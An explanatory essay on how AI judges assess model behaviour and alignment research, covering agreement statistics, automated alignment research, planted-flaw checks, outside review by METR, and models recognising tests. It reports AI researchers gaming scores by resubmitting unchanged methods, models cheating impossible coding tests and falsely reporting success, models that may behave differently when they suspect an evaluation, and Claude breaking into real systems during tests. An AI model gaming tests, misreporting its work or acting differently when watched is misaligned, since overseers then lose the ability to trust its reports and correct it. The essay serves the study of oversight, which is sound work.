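Alignment research uses AI judges for two tasks. The first is safety testing, where a judge reads a record of what a model did and decides whether the model behaved badly. The second is assessing research, where a judge decides whether a method, an experiment or an argument about safety is sound, and the researcher may also be an AI system. A person can usually check a verdict on behaviour by reading the same record, but checking a verdict on research may take an expert weeks, and for some questions no expert can be sure of the answer.

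### How well do AI judges assess behaviour?

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, runs safety tests without people. One model, the auditor, plays the user and talks to the model under test for several turns. A judge then scores the conversation for problems such as deception. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) counts 38 scores in Petri's default setup, and notes that the developers meant the tool to find behaviour quickly for people to review.

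Other 2026 papers also compared their AI judges' assessments with human judgments. *DailySafe* (2026) tests whether models notice dangers in everyday conversations that include images. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests AI agents in automatically generated scenarios, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) rates how unsafe models' written reasoning and answers are. The table shows the percentage of safety verdicts that matched for the first two papers, and the average correlations between ratings of the reasoning for *Chain of Risk*.

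| Paper | Judge | Cases | Judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DailySafe* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 89.7% | – |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | GPT-5.4 | 160 | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| *Chain of Risk* | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini Flash 3 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

These judges agree with people much better than AI judges of papers and grant applications do. But in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the judge contradicted both people in 19 of the 128 cases on which they agreed, or 15%. It still seems to match people almost as well as they match each other, because when two people disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them. A judge that was right in every undisputed case would therefore have scored 90%.

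For *DailySafe*, people rechecked the cases where they and the judge disagreed. This corrects some human errors, but it can only raise the agreement, because nobody rechecks the cases where both made the same mistake.

A judge can also reach high agreement by giving the same verdict every time, if most cases call for that verdict. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small model as the judge of 54 answers, seven of which broke the rules. A judge that always answered "compliant" would have been right 87% of the time. For most types of question, the small model did little better than a judge that always gave the same verdict, even though its prompt described the expected behaviour. A figure like 89.7% therefore means little without the share of cases that were safe.

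### AI judges of alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems do alignment research and used other AI systems to check it. They chose ten known failures, such as deceiving users, flattering them or revealing private information. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model out of it. Each copy worked as follows:

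1. It read earlier research and the other copies' results, then described its method in a short paper, before it had any results.
2. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor rejected code that differed from the description.
3. The approved code trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests.

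The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean (for three tests, the cube root of the product of the three shares), so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero.

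The monitors judged whether the research was honest, while the tests measured whether it worked. A further test, hidden from the AI researchers, checked that the improvements extended beyond the tests they had aimed at. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten failures. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The true rate could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases.

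Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The best AI method outperformed the best human one on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the AI system because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI system's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

AI judges also assess arguments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. No one can tell from a test score whether such a review is right.

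### Why is alignment research hard to judge?

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Their main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable successor. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes and have to judge how relevant the results are.

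Experts may disagree about how relevant Chen and colleagues' methods are to future failures, and therefore about what counts as progress. A researcher who expects those failures to resemble present ones will think the methods matter a lot, but one who expects new kinds of failure will not. Even in established fields, the scores of two UKRI reviewers correlated at only 0.24.

Alignment research is also a small field, so few people can review a specialised result without having worked with its authors or for the same company. There is also little material for testing a judge. With 50 expert-scored papers, chance typically moves a weak correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' by about 0.14, which could make a useless judge look fair or a fair one look good.

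Mistakes can also last a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Being wrong for decades did little damage in that case, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, the first clear evidence against them may be the harm the system does after release.

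### Should AI systems automate alignment research?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people have a real chance of automating this research safely, though there are many ways to fail. He sees the difficulty of evaluating the work as a central barrier. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof, which is easier to evaluate. He thinks AI systems could do a huge amount of this research, and that the results would help people automate the rest safely.

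Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for the first step. Their AI researchers cost about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on the ten failures close to the released model's. The results provide much less evidence about the second step, because the public tests defined success for the AI researchers.

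Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the work that such tests can't settle. They argue that undetected errors will be more of a problem in AI research than in human research, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, one might give a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.
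- Copies of one model share errors, and they can produce more research than people have time to read.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be too difficult for people to follow.

They also warn that correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each report a result that is four times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about one in a million. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case they would have reported the same results for any model. The chance that it is unsafe is then about 9%, and ten more papers with the same assumption would hardly change that figure.

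A reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong adds that work on AI capabilities ultimately has an objective test, such as revenue, and can recover from its failures, while alignment research may have only faulty human judgement. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises the concern that early successes will make people complacent before the harder work begins.

The critics explain convincingly how errors could go undetected, but they have not measured how often this happens. Bowkis and colleagues cite impossible coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those failures were easy to catch, and the tasks were not alignment research. Human research also has undetected errors, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so the case against automation depends on how the two error rates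 compare.

Chen and colleagues cite the critique and agree that their own task is safer to automate because tests fixed in advance decide whether a method works. The two sides mainly disagree about whether success on checkable problems can justify trust in AI work on problems that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on a checkable substitute is only as good as the test used to check it. For now, this supports automating work that has good tests and treating AI verdicts on everything else as advice.

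### Five checks from research assessment

Research assessment reforms and tests of AI reviewers suggest five checks on these judges. The table gives the status of each. "Inference" means the recommendation extends evidence from other settings.

| Check | Judges of behaviour | Judges of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another developer | Documented practice | Inference |
| Random re-examination by people | Documented practice | Inference |
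| Planted flaws | Documented practice | Published proposal |
| Limits on what a score may decide | Published proposal | Documented practice |
| Outside review | Published proposal | Documented practice |

### Judges from another developer

AI judges tend to favour text from related models and to share those models' mistakes, so using a judge from a different company is an obvious precaution. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) averaged the ratings of Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological and similar weapons, and GPT-5.6 declined nine. When only one judge gave a rating, the researchers used it alone, so the second opinion was most often missing for some of the most dangerous subjects.

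Judges from different developers can still give similar verdicts. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used three judges from three developers, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M2.5. The rank correlation between GLM and Kimi was 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the behaviour judged, while their correlations with MiniMax were only 0.60 to 0.73. GLM and Kimi may both be right, or they may make the same mistakes. Only a comparison with human verdicts could show which, so an organiser should choose judges whose known mistakes overlap least.

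In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that approved its code. Adding a monitor from another developer would be an inexpensive improvement. This is an inference, because nobody has measured how much more cheating it would catch.

### Random human re-examination

People often check only what an AI judge has flagged, which reveals false alarms but not misses. To find the misses, they have to check a random sample that includes cases the judge approved. They should also record their own verdict before they see the judge's, for the same reason that human reviewers should read a paper before they read the AI review.

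*DailySafe*'s sample of 300 conversations is large enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Finding rare flaws takes more work. If 2% of approved research methods had a serious flaw, experts would need to examine about 150 approved methods, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of including a flawed one. If they recognised only half of the flaws they saw, they would need to examine about 300 to have the same chance of finding one. If each examination took four hours, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, examining 300 would cost $180,000, which a large developer can afford but an academic group probably can't.

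The short papers that Chen and colleagues required would make such a sample practical, because they are meant to let a person understand and verify each method. Random re-examination works less well when experts can't recognise a flaw, because it can then show only that the judge and the experts agree.

### Planted flaws

Investigators can measure how often a judge misses flaws by giving it material with known flaws. UK AISI did this with an AI monitor that looks for cheating in its tests of new models. Staff first found examples of cheating by hand, then counted how many the monitor missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats its published counts of cheating as minimum figures.

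Investigators can also test a judge on a whole model that is known to be flawed. *When No Benchmark Exists* compared ordinary models with copies whose safety training had been deliberately undone. With the reliable combinations of auditor and judge, Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour had an AUC above 0.99, meaning that the altered model nearly always scored worse. This test is a useful minimum standard, but a judge that passes it may still miss a subtle problem.

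The check has only been proposed for research so far. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. The organisers would record which errors the second team missed and how serious they were. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing judges on completed research too recent to be in a model's training data.

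Overseers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a judge has missed. Suppose a judge finds 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and also finds 24 real errors in the same papers. If it finds real errors at the same rate, the papers contain 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 real errors, and the judge has missed six. But if real errors are harder to find and the judge catches only 40%, the papers contain 60, and it has missed 36. The second case is a serious possibility, because people can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and reviewers have probably already removed the obvious real ones. The first estimate is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the number of errors missed.

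### Limits on what a score may decide

A score used to guide research shouldn't also be used to certify it. Chen and colleagues kept these uses apart when comparing research methods. The AI researchers tried to raise their scores on the public tests, and the team then used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods. For the final check, the team used Petri, which had played no part in that choice.

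A score should also be used only for conclusions it can support. *When No Benchmark Exists* reports that Petri's developers found its absolute scores unstable but comparisons between models still informative. A developer could reasonably say that its new model deceived users less often than the old one in the same tests, but could not conclude from the score alone that the new model is safe to release.

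This suggests that AI judges can make easily reversed decisions on their own, such as which of 150 methods to try next. A decision to release a model, or to let it do research with less supervision, is more like denying someone a job. An accountable person should make that decision, after considering how different pieces of evidence might share the same mistake.

### Outside review: METR and Anthropic

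METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. Its October review is one of the clearest examples of what an outsider can and can't establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Anthropic based this argument on eight claims, including that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

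METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their training or the safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic removed from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

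Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported the conclusion but could not check that evidence against the original records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

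Reviewers with access to more material can find factual errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey about whether a model could automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, six METR staff can now use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR used extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the risk had been low. It added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning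 threshold.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where they have to take METR's word.

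Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would normally have to decline the audit.

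METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever it receives. The objection about authority remains, because METR can only publish its opinion, whereas Clarivate can withhold a journal's Impact Factor whether or not the publisher agrees. The experience of research assessment suggests that outside review will change behaviour more if a regulator, customer or insurer has to act on it.

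Outside review of the AI judges themselves is at an earlier stage. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use of its models and would detect a model operating outside the developer's control. Apollo Research, which made the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

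### What if the model recognises the test?

Unlike a published paper, a model may change its behaviour when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

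A developer that runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour can normally be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. If the model suspected a test in 960 of the tests, and the developer counts only the other 40, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. That limit may be too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would. But the 40 may also be unusual cases that don't represent the rest.

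Even a judge that described every transcript correctly could leave the developer with no evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. Apollo Research had this problem in January 2026 when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no severe misalignment, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was probably being tested. According to Anthropic's own documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

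Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They could then check whether the model suspects it is being tested without saying so, or alter its internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes. Developers have used the second method at least once, on Claude Mythos Preview, but giving outsiders routine access to it is still a proposal.

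### When one company makes the judge and the model

An AI developer often builds both the model and its judge, and also decides what to publish about the results, whereas Clarivate counts citations to papers it doesn't write. The nearest equivalent to such a developer in research assessment is Elsevier, which publishes journals and owns the citation database Scopus, but anyone can compare Scopus with other databases.

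Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both the risk and the usefulness of such an arrangement. The company had used AI agents to search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered them only while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

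Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could have read. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Rediscovering four incidents is a weak test, because a search with a 30% chance of missing each one would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Mixing a few hundred realistic invented incidents into the transcripts would have given a much better estimate of the share the search missed. This recommendation is an inference from AISI's practice with its own monitor.

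The overlap can extend to the testing systems. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. Even an honest mistake could then affect the model and the test in the same way. An outside evaluator can catch such a mistake by running at least some tests on separate systems, but not by only reading the developer's report.

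### Checks that citations never allowed

If an AI judge is stored, investigators can repeat its assessments exactly, or change one detail and keep everything else the same. They can't test citation counts this way, because nobody can publish a paper a second time under the same conditions. *When No Benchmark Exists* ran each combination of models ten times on the same scenarios. Little of the variation in scores came from the auditor or the judge. Most came from the model under test, as it should, since the scores are meant to describe that model.

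The method used in the experiment with altered versions of accepted papers could also test judges of alignment research, though this is an inference. An investigator could remove an essential control experiment from a paper, leave the confident conclusion in place, and see whether the judge's score falls.
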